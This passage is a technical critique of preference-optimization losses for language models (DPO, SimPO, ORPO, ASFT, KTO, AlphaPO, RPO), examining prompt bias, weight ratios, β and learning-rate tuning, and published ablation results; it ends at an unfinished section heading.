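In their tuned comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues found a clear advantage for pairwise losses with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, and little difference with Llama 3.2 3B. Their explanation starts with prompt bias, their term for the average score of a prompt's responses in the dataset. The responses to some prompts may all score high and the responses to others may all score low, but this doesn't affect which response to a given prompt is better.

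Once a model has learned part of the ranking, further training can change the gaps between scores, which helps correct pairs that are still in the wrong order. It can also shift all the scores for a prompt together without changing their order. A pairwise loss rewards only changes in the gaps, while a pointwise loss also rewards the common shift and keeps adjusting the scores of pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The hypothesis is that this uses capacity that the model could have applied to harder pairs.

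The size of the effect should then depend on how hard the task is for the model. If the task is very hard, the model has too little capacity to remove the bias under either kind of loss, so the results are similar. If it is easy, the model can remove the bias and still learn the ranking. The gap between the losses should appear at intermediate difficulty, where removing the bias leaves too little capacity to learn the hard pairs.

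One difficulty is that all log-ratios are zero at the start of training, so every prompt has the same average score and there is no prompt bias to remove. Any bias must develop during training, and a pointwise loss would mostly counteract it as it appears. In ASFT, however, the log-odds differ between prompts from the start because some responses are more predictable to the model than others.

### The toy experiment

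Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the idea in a small artificial problem. Each of the 2,000 samples in a run consisted of a prompt, represented by a random number x between 0 and 1, and two responses, each represented by a random quality value. They centred each pair of values to sum to zero. In the biased condition they then added 0.9 to both values whenever x was below 0.5, and in the unbiased condition they added nothing. The response with the higher value almost always became the chosen one.

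The model was a neural network with one hidden layer of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or 8 units. It took x and a response's value as inputs and produced a score. It was trained for 100 passes over 80% of the samples with β = 1, and the learning rate was chosen by accuracy on the remaining 20%. Results were averaged over 1,000 random seeds. DPO, SimPO and ORPO are the same loss in this setting because the network outputs the score directly.

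They measured accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response had the higher score, and the intraclass correlation, which measures prompt bias:

ICC = 2 Var(average score of the pair) / Var(all scores) − 1

The ICC is −1 if every pair has the same average score and 1 if scores differ only between prompts. It is about 0.66 for the biased input values before training.

Without bias, all the losses reached the same accuracy at every network size, and the ICC approached −1 as the networks grew. With bias, the pointwise losses reduced the ICC, while under the pairwise losses it levelled off at a higher value. The losses' accuracies overlapped with one hidden unit, the pairwise losses were more accurate with three, and the accuracies converged again above four. Gorbatovski and colleagues liken one unit to the 3B model on UltraFeedback, three units to the 8B model, and the larger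 networks to the 3B model on summarisation.

The experiment shows that removing prompt bias can interfere with ranking when nothing else differs between the losses. This seems to depend more on whether training finds a solution to both problems than on the network's capacity to represent one. A single hidden unit can rank every pair correctly by passing on the response's value, since the higher value wins whatever x is. Two more units can form a steep step in x that cancels almost all of the bias. Three units are therefore enough to represent a solution to both problems, yet the gap is most evident at that size.

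The problem also involves no language model or reference model, and the network's scores are unconstrained, unlike probabilities, which must sum to 1. Accuracy measures only how well the network ranks given responses, whereas AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard evaluate text that a model generates. A model can rank responses well and still generate poor ones, because generation depends on the probabilities of responses that aren't in any pair.

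### Prompt bias in the language models

Gorbatovski and colleagues also computed the ICC for their best-tuned language models, on training and validation pairs. The ICC was higher under the pairwise losses for Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, as the hypothesis predicts. The results for Llama 3.2 3B were mixed on both UltraFeedback and summarisation.

They read these results as support for the hypothesis, but the summarisation result fits it poorly. If summarisation is easy enough for the model to both remove the bias and learn the ranking, the pointwise losses should produce a lower ICC there, as they did in the larger toy networks. The mixed result on UltraFeedback is less of a problem because, under the hypothesis, the 3B model lacks the capacity to remove the bias.

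The ICC is also an imperfect measure for comparing losses, because it depends on the margins as well as the prompt bias. Suppose the average scores of the prompts have a variance of 1. The ICC is then −0.6 if every margin is 4 and 0 if every margin is 2, although the bias is the same. A loss that produces smaller margins will therefore have a higher ICC even if its prompt bias is no greater. The comparison also mixes log-ratios with log-odds, whose variances need not be related.

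Another weakness is that Gorbatovski and colleagues did not measure capacity, but inferred from the results that the 3B model was too weak for UltraFeedback and more than strong enough for summarisation. Because the hypothesis predicts no gap when a task is either too hard or too easy for the model, it can explain the absence of a gap almost anywhere. It does, however, make the testable prediction that the gap on UltraFeedback should close again for a sufficiently large model.

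### Shared parameters and shifts in the scores

The invariance theorem applies to the loss, but a real model cannot shift scores freely. Raising the log-ratio of every possible response by c would multiply the total probability by e^c, and that total must stay at 1. This hardly restricts the responses in a dataset, because they hold almost none of the probability. The parameters that the responses share restrict their scores more.

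Adding the formulas for the changes in the two log-probabilities, with both weights equal to d, gives

Δz_w + Δz_l ≈ ηd(‖s_w‖² − ‖s_l‖²)

A pairwise loss on log-ratios therefore moves the average score whenever the two likelihood gradients differ in length. In the earlier example, with gradient lengths of 2 and 3 and a cosine of 0.8, one DPO step with d = 1 lowers the sum of the log-probabilities by 5η and raises the margin by 3.4η. The fall in the sum does not itself lower the loss, but it is larger than the change in the margin. Raising the chosen weight to 1.2 would reduce this fall to 3.2η.

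Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns a hypothetical shift and that pairwise training can change the prompt bias as a side effect. This may well be the main source of the bias in log-ratios. In that case, a pointwise loss counteracts a shift that the shared parameters would otherwise cause, and whether this uses any capacity depends on the gradients, which the theorem does not cover.

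### Should the average score be zero?

Gorbatovski and colleagues leave open whether removing prompt bias is desirable. The derivation of DPO suggests that some of it should stay, because a response's log-ratio under the optimal model is R(x, y)/β − log Z(x), and Z(x) differs between prompts.

For example, suppose that good responses have a reward of ½ and bad ones −½, the values that Xiao and colleagues assign to chosen and rejected responses, and let β be 0.1. If half of the reference model's responses to a prompt are good, the optimal log-ratios are 0.69 for good responses and −9.31 for bad ones. If only a tenth are good, the optimal log-ratios are 2.30 and −7.70. The margin is 10 in both cases, but the average of the two log-ratios is −4.31 in the first and −2.70 in the second. The probability of good responses has to rise more on a prompt where the reference model rarely produces them.

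Cal-DPO's targets at this β are +5 and −5 for every prompt. A log-ratio of +5 multiplies a response's probability by 148, which is impossible for all the good responses if together they already have a tenth of the total probability. A model can still approach the target for a single training response, because that response starts with almost no probability, but doing so is closer to memorising the response than to learning the optimal model.

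In theory, NCA does not have this problem, because its optimum contains the correct log Z(x). With a single pair per prompt, though, its estimate of Z(x) is crude. NCA pulls the scaled chosen score towards log 2, which at β = 1 is the right value if exactly half of the reference model's responses are as good as the chosen one. For other prompts, log 2 is too high or too low. Pairwise losses don't need this estimate because Z(x) cancels, which is a reason to prefer them regardless of capacity.

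### The parallel with learning to rank

In learning to rank, which is used in search engines, a model scores documents for a query. Researchers similarly distinguish pointwise losses, which fit each document's relevance, from pairwise losses, which fit the order of two documents. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) maps preference training onto this framework, with the prompt as the query and the responses as the documents. DPO then corresponds to the pairwise logistic loss of RankNet, an established ranking method, and a version of SLiC-HF corresponds to the pairwise hinge loss of RankSVM.

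They then compared the two classes directly. For each prompt, they sampled eight responses from a fine-tuned T5 model with 770 million parameters, and a larger model estimated how likely each response was to beat the others. They trained the T5 model with each loss, and the larger model compared its new responses with the SFT targets. The table shows the win rates in per cent.

| Loss | TL;DR | Anthropic-HH |
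|---|---|---|
| Pointwise squared error | 49.4 | 57.6 |
| Pointwise logistic | 64.1 | 71.4 |
| Pairwise hinge | 87.2 | 89.7 |
| Pairwise logistic (DPO) | 88.5 | 91.1 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that fitting the value of each response is not enough and that preference information is critical. But their experiment also put the pointwise losses at a disadvantage in other ways. It used a β of 0.05 for every loss, and the targets for the squared-error loss were poorly chosen. That loss fitted β times the log-ratio to a label between 0 and 1, so the target log-ratios ran from 0 to 20, and even the worst response had no target below its likelihood under the reference model. The pointwise logistic loss does push poor responses below that likelihood, and it did better than the squared-error loss on both datasets. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned β for each loss, the gap between pairwise and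 pointwise losses on TL;DR summaries almost disappeared.

In search, adding a constant to every document's score for a query doesn't change the results, so a ranking model doesn't need to learn that constant. A language model's scores come from the probabilities that generate its text, so a shift that preserves the order of responses can still change what the model writes. Evidence from search therefore supports using pairwise losses to learn an order, but it is weaker evidence about what a language model will generate.

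### Unpaired data

A pairwise loss needs two responses to the same prompt, but much feedback comes in other forms, such as a user's approval or disapproval of a single response. With only one score per prompt, a shift-invariant loss would satisfy L(r) = L(r + c) for every c, so it would be constant and the model could learn nothing from it. A loss for single responses therefore has to compare the score with either a fixed target or a baseline drawn from other examples.

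KTO was designed to train on individual responses labeled "desirable" or "undesirable". Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that these labels are more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preferences. They report that KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters when they split each preference pair into two examples, and that it could match DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples.

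The weights λ_w and λ_l let developers correct for an imbalance between desirable and undesirable examples. With one desirable example for every nine undesirable ones, setting λ_w to nine times λ_l gives the two groups equal total weight at the start of training. DPO has no comparable setting, because every pair contains one response of each kind.

Later work has used KTO where feedback naturally comes as single labels. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it to train models that write code, with a binary label for each program. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right.

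However, prompt bias is harder to correct with unpaired data. If users approve of nearly every answer to easy prompts and few answers to hard ones, a pointwise loss makes mediocre answers to the easy prompts more likely and fairly good answers to the hard ones less likely. KTO's shared baseline cannot correct this because it is the same for both kinds of prompt. Comparing two responses to the same prompt would separate the quality of the answer from the difficulty of the prompt, so developers who can collect pairs have a reason to do so even if they then train with a pointwise loss.

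## The response score and its scale

Each response's weight includes the slope of its score with respect to its log-probability as a factor, so the choice of score affects the weights. In a pairwise loss without extra terms, the ratio between the two responses' weights depends only on these slopes.

The table compares five scores. As before, n is the number of tokens and p is the length-normalized probability. M is the margin between the two log-ratios.

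| Score | Formula | Slope | Weight ratio d_w/d_l |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | log(π/π_ref) | 1 | 1 |
| Mean log-probability | log p | 1/n | n_l/n_w |
| Log-odds | log(p/(1 − p)) | 1/(n(1 − p)) | (n_l/n_w)(1 − p_l)/(1 − p_w) |
| AlphaPO | (1 − p^(−α))/α | p^(−α)/n | (n_l/n_w)(p_l/p_w)^α |
| Forward KL | −π_ref/π | π_ref/π | exp(−M) |

### Log-odds

ORPO and ASFT, in the form used here, take the odds of p, a typical probability for a single token. The factor 1/(1 − p) is then 2 at p = 0.5 and 10 at p = 0.9. If they used the plain probability π of the whole response instead, the log-odds would be almost identical to the log-probability. For a response with a probability of 10^−52, the factor 1/(1 − π) differs from 1 only in the 52nd decimal place.

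The log-odds therefore give extra weight to the response that is already more likely under the model. If two responses have the same length, and p is 0.5 for the chosen one and 0.4 for the rejected one, the ratio of the chosen weight to the rejected weight is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Swapping the two values of p makes the ratio 0.83.

*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) showed that when p_w and p_l are close, ORPO's preference term is nearly SimPO's loss without γ, with β replaced by 1/(1 − p_l). ORPO's original formula has no β, but its use of odds introduces this factor, which varies from pair to pair. At p_l = 0.4, the factor is 1.67.

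### AlphaPO and the forward-KL score

*AlphaPO* (Gupta, Tang and colleagues, 2025) adds a parameter α that changes the shape of SimPO's score. The score approaches SimPO's log p as α approaches 0. It is 1 − 1/p at α = 1 and p − 1 at α = −1. A positive α gives more weight to the less likely response, whereas the log-odds give more weight to the more likely one.

The next table shows the chosen and rejected weights for two responses of equal length, one with a mean log-probability of −1 and the other with −2. It uses β = 1 and γ = 0 and leaves out the common factor 1/n.

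| α | Chosen response more likely | Chosen response less likely |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.163, 0.060 | 0.076, 0.205 |
| 0 (SimPO) | 0.269, 0.269 | 0.731, 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.025, 0.069 | 7.32, 2.69 |

At α = 1, the chosen response's weight is about 290 times as large in a wrongly ordered pair as in a correctly ordered one, compared with less than 3 times under SimPO. A large positive α therefore concentrates training on pairs the model gets wrong, which would also increase the influence of wrong labels.

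Gupta and colleagues prove a condition under which the chosen likelihood rises. Rewritten in log-probabilities, it is the lower limit of the disentanglement band, with the weight ratio from the last column of the first table. On wrongly ordered pairs a large enough α always satisfies it. (Their formula for the threshold value of α has the fraction of gradient terms upside down, but the theorem behind it is correct.)

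The AlphaPO paper reports that when Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained with α from −2 to 2, likelihoods moved most for α near 0 and least at the extremes. A slightly positive α gave the best results on AlpacaEval 2. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate was 39.2% for DPO, 42.1% for SimPO and 45.4% for AlphaPO. On Gemma-2-9B, AlphaPO's advantage was negligible, and it did slightly worse than both DPO and SimPO on Arena-Hard. AlphaPO also has one more setting to tune than SimPO, and the extra tuning alone makes a higher best score more likely.

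The forward-KL score comes from f-DPO, a generalization of DPO that replaces the KL penalty with other measures of distance. If the penalty is β times the sum of π_ref f(π/π_ref) over all responses, then setting the derivative of the penalized reward to zero gives an implicit reward of β f′(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The usual KL penalty has f(u) = u log u, which leads to the log-ratio. The forward KL divergence averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference model's responses, so f(u) = −log u and the score is −π_ref/π.

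Its weight ratio, exp(−M), is the ratio x_2/x_1 that Feng and colleagues derived for DPO. The imbalance they described is present here but not in DPO's weights. Suppose β = 0.005 and the chosen response stays at its reference probability. The rejected weight starts at 0.0025, rises to a peak of 0.28 when the rejected log-ratio reaches about −5.5, and is almost zero at −8. At the peak, it is more than 250 times the chosen weight.

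Gorbatovski and colleagues used each of the five scores in a pairwise loss and trained Qwen2.5-14B on mathematical reasoning. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 32.8% with either log-ratios (DPO) or log-odds (ORPO), 31.6% with AlphaPO's score, 31.5% with SimPO's and 28.4% with the forward-KL score. Only the forward-KL score, which has the most lopsided weights, did clearly worse than the others. AlphaPO's lead over SimPO was large on AlpacaEval 2 but is within the noise here.

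### Length normalization as a choice of weight

A log-probability is a sum over tokens, so a small change per token adds up to a large one in a long response. Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.1. The log-ratios rise by 30 and 10, so DPO's margin grows by 20, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. Both mean log-probabilities rise by 0.1, so SimPO's margin does not change.

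For this pair, SimPO's weight ratio is one third, while DPO's is 1. If the chosen response were the shorter one, SimPO's ratio would be 3. Normalization also shifts weight between pairs, so at the same margin, a pair of 100-token responses gets three times the weight of a pair of 300-token responses.

Some descriptions don't show this effect. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), for example, lists coefficients of equal size for SimPO's two responses because it counts the factor 1/n as part of the gradient rather than the coefficient.

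Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute DPO's tendency to produce long answers to the ratio π(y_l | x)/π(y_w | x), which depends strongly on length. Feng and colleagues make the same argument, but the ratio disappears when we work in log-probabilities. A better explanation is that the response score sums over tokens. In preference data the chosen response is often longer, so raising the likelihood of every token tends to widen the margin.

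Their remedy works under either explanation. It multiplies the log-probabilities of tokens beyond the shorter response's length by a constant between 0 and 1. With a constant of 0.5, the last 200 tokens of the 300-token response count as 100, and the uniform rise of 0.1 per token produces a margin of 10 instead of 20. They report that the remedy produces answers 10 to 40% shorter than DPO's, with better benchmark results.

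### Reference models and target margins

The reference model doesn't affect the slope of a log-ratio. In a pairwise loss it only adds a constant to each pair's margin:

β(r_w − r_l) = β(z_w − z_l) − β(log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x))

DPO is a loss on plain log-probabilities with a separate target margin for each pair. If the reference log-probabilities are −120 for the chosen response and −100 for the rejected one, the target at β = 0.1 is −2, so DPO sets a lower target for pairs that the reference model orders wrongly. SimPO replaces these targets with one constant, γ. Gupta and colleagues point out that a reference model in AlphaPO would instead give each response its own β.

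SimPO's weights are proportional to σ(γ − βM), where M is now the margin between mean log-probabilities. Raising γ doesn't change the weight ratio between chosen and rejected responses, but it makes the weights more even across pairs. A pair at βM = −1 gets 2.7 times the weight of a pair at βM = 1 when γ = 0, 1.8 times when γ = 1, and only 1.1 times when γ = 3. Lowering β also evens out the weights, so the effects of the two settings partly overlap.

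Meng and colleagues recommend a γ between 0.5 and 1.5 with a β of 2 to 2.5, and found that answers improve and then get worse as γ rises. Gupta and colleagues saw the same pattern, and also found that answers were longer at high γ. When Zhao and colleagues tuned β for DPO and then added a target margin, performance fell steadily as the margin increased. They conclude that γ helps SimPO by acting as a hypothetical reference model that always favors the chosen response by the same amount. Their loss therefore uses a weighted average of the real reference model's target and γ, and an intermediate weighting worked better than using either alone.

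### Small β makes the losses coincide

The expansion −log σ(u) ≈ log 2 − u/2 + u²/8, which holds for small u, shows how closely the pairwise and pointwise logistic losses agree at small β:

Pairwise: log 2 − (β/2)(r_w − r_l) + (β²/8)(r_w − r_l)²

Pointwise: 2 log 2 − (β/2)(r_w − r_l) + (β²/8)(r_w² + r_l²)

The pointwise and pairwise losses have the same linear terms. Apart from a constant, the pointwise loss is larger by β² r_w r_l/4, and the next correction is of order β⁴. Differentiating this cross term shows that, compared with the pairwise loss, the pointwise loss changes the chosen weight by −βr_l/2 and the rejected weight by βr_w/2, as fractions of the starting weight β/2. For a chosen log-ratio of −4 and a rejected log-ratio of −14, the changes are +70% and −20% at β = 0.1, but only +2.1% and −0.6% at β = 0.003.

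The other losses on log-ratios have the same limit. For small β, each is a constant minus a multiple of the margin M. The subtracted term is βM/4 for NCA and APO-Zero, and M/β for IPO and Cal-DPO. A loss of −M is the unlikelihood baseline, which produced meaningless text for Rafailov and colleagues because its weights are constant. If tuned losses work well near this limit, low learning rates and a single pass over the data must be largely what prevents this failure, since the weights hardly fall.

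The tuned values are small. The table below lists the best settings Gorbatovski and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback. The last column shows how much the margin or a log-ratio must change for one of the weights to move 10% from its starting value.

| Loss | Best β | Change needed for 10% |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 0.001 | margin of 50 |
| DPO | 0.003 | margin of 67 |
| Cal-DPO | 0.0003 | log-ratio of 167 |
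| APO-Zero | 0.003 | log-ratio of 218 |
| NCA | 0.0003 | log-ratio of 222 |

If a margin of 67 came entirely from a 300-token rejected response, the average token would lose a fifth of its probability, which is quite possible. With a log-ratio of −222, the average token would lose half. So the losses almost certainly coincide early in training, and the three pointwise losses may stay close to the common limit until the end.

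This supports the premise that tuning brings the weights close together, but it makes it harder to explain why pairwise losses scored about 5 points higher than pointwise ones on this model. The search covered β down to 0.001 for DPO and APO-Zero and 0.0001 for NCA, with overlapping learning rates. If the weights had stayed at their limit over that whole range, every loss could have matched DPO with a small enough β. Either the log-ratios grew large enough to move the weights away from their limit, or something other than the weights caused the gap.

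The premise does not hold on mathematics. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best β was 0.1 for DPO and 0.001 for NCA. At these values, DPO's weights change by 10% at a margin of 2, while NCA's change by that much only at a log-ratio of 67. Yet average accuracy was 30.2% with DPO and 28.6% with NCA, a smaller relative difference than between the pairwise and pointwise results on Llama 3.1 8B. Similar weights are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for similar results.

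### Comparing β across scores

The best β for SimPO is much larger than the best β for DPO, mostly because SimPO multiplies β by a mean over the response's tokens, while DPO multiplies it by a sum. For a 300-token response, a SimPO β of 1 corresponds to a DPO β of about 0.0033. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, the ratio between the tuned values is roughly what you would expect from typical response lengths.

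| Model and data | DPO β | SimPO β | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, TL;DR | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 0.003 | 1 | 333 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.005 | 2 | 400 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.1 | 20 | 200 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | 0.05 | 20 | 400 |

The ratio is smallest for TL;DR, where the responses are short summaries. ORPO's best β on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.5. The odds multiply this by 1.67 at p_l = 0.4, which gives 0.83, close to SimPO's value of 1.

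### Adding β to ORPO and ASFT

ORPO and ASFT originally had no β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. Gorbatovski and colleagues removed the SFT terms, trained both losses after a separate SFT stage, and multiplied the log-odds by an adjustable β. The table shows the gain over β = 1 in percentage points. The TL;DR column uses Llama 3.2 3B's win rate as judged by GPT-4, and the other column uses Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate.

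| Loss | TL;DR | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | +7.0 | +3.46 |
| ASFT | +43.4 | +8.27 |

With the best β, ASFT won 87.2% of TL;DR comparisons. Without it, ASFT must have won about 44%, not far above the SFT model's 35.6%.

The weights may explain why ASFT gained so much more. For responses of equal length, ORPO's weight ratio is (1 − p_l)/(1 − p_w) at every β. ASFT's ratio depends on β. Suppose p_w is 0.4 and training lowers p_l from 0.3 to 0.05.

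| Loss | Ratio at p_l = 0.3 | Ratio at p_l = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| ASFT, β = 1 | 2.3 | 19 |
| ASFT, β = 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| ASFT, β = 0.001 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| ORPO, any β | 1.2 | 1.6 |

At β = 1, ASFT soon becomes close to SFT on the chosen response, because the push against the rejected response fades. A small β maintains that push and makes ASFT's weights nearly proportional to ORPO's. The best values for ASFT were 0.001 on TL;DR and 0.1 on UltraFeedback. For ORPO, β changes only how the loss distributes weight among pairs, which is consistent with its smaller gain.

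### Learning rate, β and Adam

Under plain gradient descent, DPO's first step is proportional to ηβ, where η is the learning rate, so doubling β and halving η leaves the step unchanged. Under Adam, β hardly affects the early steps, and their size depends almost entirely on η.

β still matters later, through the size of the scores at which the weights bend. If a dataset contains conflicting labels and training continues until the gradients balance, the final margins are proportional to 1/β, whatever the learning rate. If training stops long before that, the margins are roughly proportional to η, whatever β is. A single pass over the data usually lies somewhere between, so a higher learning rate and a lower β both carry the model further from the reference, and one can partly replace the other.

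Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted quality against η/β, the ratio of the learning rate to β. For each loss, the curves for the 3B and 8B Llama models looked similar, apart from a small shift along the η/β axis. Losses with log-ratio scores were less prone to a drop in quality at unsuitable settings, but their best results were no higher. The plot is better evidence about the effect of β than about the trade-off between β and the learning rate, because DPO's β varied by a factor of 100 in this search and the learning rate by a factor of about 3 at most.

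Adam also weakens the slowing effect of DPO's falling weight. With the settings in these experiments, Adam's running estimate of gradient size covers roughly the last 20 steps. If the weights of all pairs decline together over hundreds of steps, the estimate declines with them and the updates stay about as large as before. Hard pairs still count for more than easy ones that appear at about the same time.

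The experiments cap the norm of each batch's gradient at 2, which limits Adam's insensitivity to scale. IPO at β = 0.001 starts with weights of 1,000, so the cap probably applies at almost every early step. DPO at β = 0.003 starts with weights of 0.0015, so its gradients should rarely reach the cap.

When gradients are very small, Adam's updates shrink because of the constant, usually 10^−8, that it adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. NCA's starting weights at β = 0.0003 are 0.000075. If the batch average of s_w − s_l has a norm of 10, a typical entry of the loss gradient in an 8-billion-parameter model is about 8 × 10^−9, slightly below that constant. Lowering β further would then act like lowering the learning rate. This is one way losses with nearly proportional weights could still train different models.

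### Ablations in RainbowPO and RPO

Zhao and colleagues divided the differences between more than ten losses into seven components and tested them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. The table shows how many points the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 changed when each component was added to DPO alone and to DPO with length normalization. DPO alone scored 41.9%.

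| Component | Added to DPO | Added to normalized DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | +2.4 | – |
| Mixed reference | −1.7 | +3.2 |
| Contextual scaling | −0.7 | +1.7 |
| Target margin | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| Rejection sampling | +1.0 | −1.1 |
| Squared loss, as in IPO | −2.4 | – |
| SFT term | – | −4.4 |

Contextual scaling gives each pair its own β, which is larger when the reference model's predictions along the two responses are more certain. Rejection sampling changes which responses enter the dataset.

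The standard error of each win rate is about 0.8 points, so several of these differences could be chance. RainbowPO, which combines length normalization, the mixed reference and contextual scaling, reached 51.7%. Removing length normalization lowered the win rate by 6.0 points, removing contextual scaling by 3.1, and removing the mixed reference by 1.1. A change to the learning-rate warm-up, which is unrelated to the loss, had earlier added 1.1 points.

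After one pass over the data, RainbowPO scored 48.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and SimPO scored 48.0%. RainbowPO's 3.3-point lead appeared only after three passes. Zhao and colleagues also chose their settings using AlpacaEval 2, and tuning on the test benchmark favours the method with the most settings.

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner test. It uses a large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, in place of a human judge, both to label the training pairs and to evaluate the trained models. The experiment therefore directly measures how well each method optimises the preferences it was given.

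The RPO framework fits the scaled margin βM to a target ηΔ, where Δ is the reward gap between the responses and η is here a scaling constant. With a logistic comparison, the chosen and rejected responses both have weight β(σ(ηΔ) − σ(βM)), which becomes DPO's weight when the gap is infinite. With a squared distance, both weights are proportional to ηΔ − βM. The table gives the win rates, in per cent, of Llama 3 models trained with tuned settings against the SFT model on held-out prompts.

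| Method | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 71.6 | 79.6 |
| DPO | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| RPO, logistic | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| KTO | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| RPO, squared | 63.3 | 72.1 |
| RPO, logistic, four responses | 70.2 | 77.1 |
| The same, sampled during training | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| The same, with a learned reward model | 57.3 | 52.9 |

The 8B figures are averages of three runs, and the 70B figures come from single runs. SimPO, DPO and logistic RPO performed similarly. The squared distance did worse at both sizes, as the squared loss did in RainbowPO's ablation. The shape of the weight curve therefore seems to matter more than the choice between a log-ratio and a mean log-probability. Using four responses per prompt instead of two made no consistent difference.

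Zhao and colleagues found length normalization to be the most valuable component, yet SimPO, which includes it, had no clear advantage over DPO in Sun and colleagues' study. This may be because the two studies measure quality differently. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, with GPT-4 as the judge, normalization raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.4 points but the ordinary win rate by only 0.1, and answers became about a tenth shorter. Sun and colleagues did not correct their win rate for length, so it would not reward shorter answers of the same quality.

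The source of the responses and rewards mattered more than any of these choices. Sampling responses during training added about 8 points at both sizes when the judge supplied the rewards. When Sun and colleagues replaced the judge with a reward model trained on the preference pairs, the 70B model barely improved on SFT. As training went on, the reward model's rewards kept rising while the judge's fell.

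## Supervised training inside the loss or before it

ORPO and ASFT skip the separate SFT stage that usually precedes preference training. They start from the pretrained base model and minimise an SFT term on the chosen response plus λ times a preference term. As in CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF, the SFT term adds a constant to the chosen weight d_w and does not change the rejected weight d_l. Once the hinge's weight in SLiC-HF drops to zero for a pair, the loss on that pair is plain SFT.

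### The likelihood term inside ASFT and ORPO

Let p_w and p_l be the length-normalized probabilities of the two responses, and average the SFT loss over tokens so that it equals −log p_w. The logistic function undoes the log-odds: σ(log(p/(1 − p))) is just p. The preference term of ASFT is therefore

−log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l) = −log p_w − log(1 − p_l)

This is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier, with the chosen response labelled "yes" and the rejected one "no". Its first part is already the SFT loss. Adding the explicit SFT term gives

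L_ASFT = −(1 + λ) log p_w − λ log(1 − p_l)

so the explicit term only changes the balance between the two parts. At λ = 0.1, the value that Wang and colleagues used, the balance is 11 to 1. With the plain probabilities of their printed formula, the second part would have almost no gradient and ASFT would amount to SFT, so their experiments presumably used averages.

For ORPO, writing out the odds gives

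−log σ(r_w − r_l) = −log p_w − log(1 − p_l) + log Q, where Q = p_w(1 − p_l) + p_l(1 − p_w)

Q is the probability of getting exactly one head from two independent coins that land heads with probabilities p_w and p_l. Q cannot exceed 1, so log Q is never positive and ORPO's loss is never larger than ASFT's. Gorbatovski and colleagues, who derived both identities, add the condition that p_w + p_l is at most 1. Length-normalized probabilities can violate that condition, but the inequality holds without it.

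They conclude that the preference terms of ASFT and ORPO already contain −log p_w, which may make the explicit SFT term redundant. That is right for ASFT, but in ORPO log Q cancels part of the likelihood term. Leaving out the factor 1/n_w, ASFT's preference term gives the chosen response a weight of 1, while ORPO's gives it a weight of p_l/Q, which goes to zero as p_l does. Any loss can be written as −log p_w plus a remainder, so the weights are a better guide than the formula to whether a loss contains SFT. For example, DDRO and the related DIL-UKL have a constant d_w of 1, so they contain SFT although neither has a term by that name.

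The table gives the chosen and rejected weights for p_w = 0.4, λ = 1 and responses of equal length, omitting the common factor 1/n.

| Loss | Weights at p_l = 0.3 | Ratio | Weights at p_l = 0.05 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASFT, preference term only | 1.00, 0.43 | 2.3 | 1.00, 0.05 | 19 |
| ASFT with SFT term | 2.00, 0.43 | 4.7 | 2.00, 0.05 | 38 |
| ORPO, preference term only | 0.65, 0.56 | 1.2 | 0.12, 0.08 | 1.6 |
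| ORPO with SFT term | 1.65, 0.56 | 3.0 | 1.12, 0.08 | 15 |

The SFT term doubles ASFT's ratio in both columns. It multiplies ORPO's ratio by 2.5 at first and by 9 once the rejected response has become unlikely, so removing the term should change ORPO more.

### Does minimising ASFT minimise ORPO?

ASFT's loss is an upper bound on ORPO's, but ORPO's loss can still rise while ASFT's falls. Gorbatovski and colleagues infer from the bound that minimising ASFT "automatically minimizes" ORPO, which holds only in the limiting case where ASFT's loss falls to zero. Neither loss can be negative, so ORPO's must then be zero too. But ASFT's loss reaches zero only if p_w is 1 and p_l is 0 on every pair, which no realistic training run achieves.

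If a training step raises p_w from 0.30 to 0.35 and p_l from 0.05 to 0.15, with λ = 1, ASFT's loss falls from 2.46 to 2.26 because the chosen response is more likely. ORPO's loss rises from 1.32 to 1.33 because the ratio of the odds drops from 8.1 to 3.1. The losses still move in opposite directions without the SFT terms, with ASFT's falling from 1.26 to 1.21 and ORPO's rising from 0.12 to 0.28.

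Gorbatovski and colleagues also cite the bound to explain why ASFT scores lower than ORPO on benchmarks. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the first inference, because if minimising ASFT's loss automatically minimised ORPO's, ASFT should train a model about as good as ORPO's. An inequality between two losses does not determine which one trains the better model.

### The original evidence for one stage

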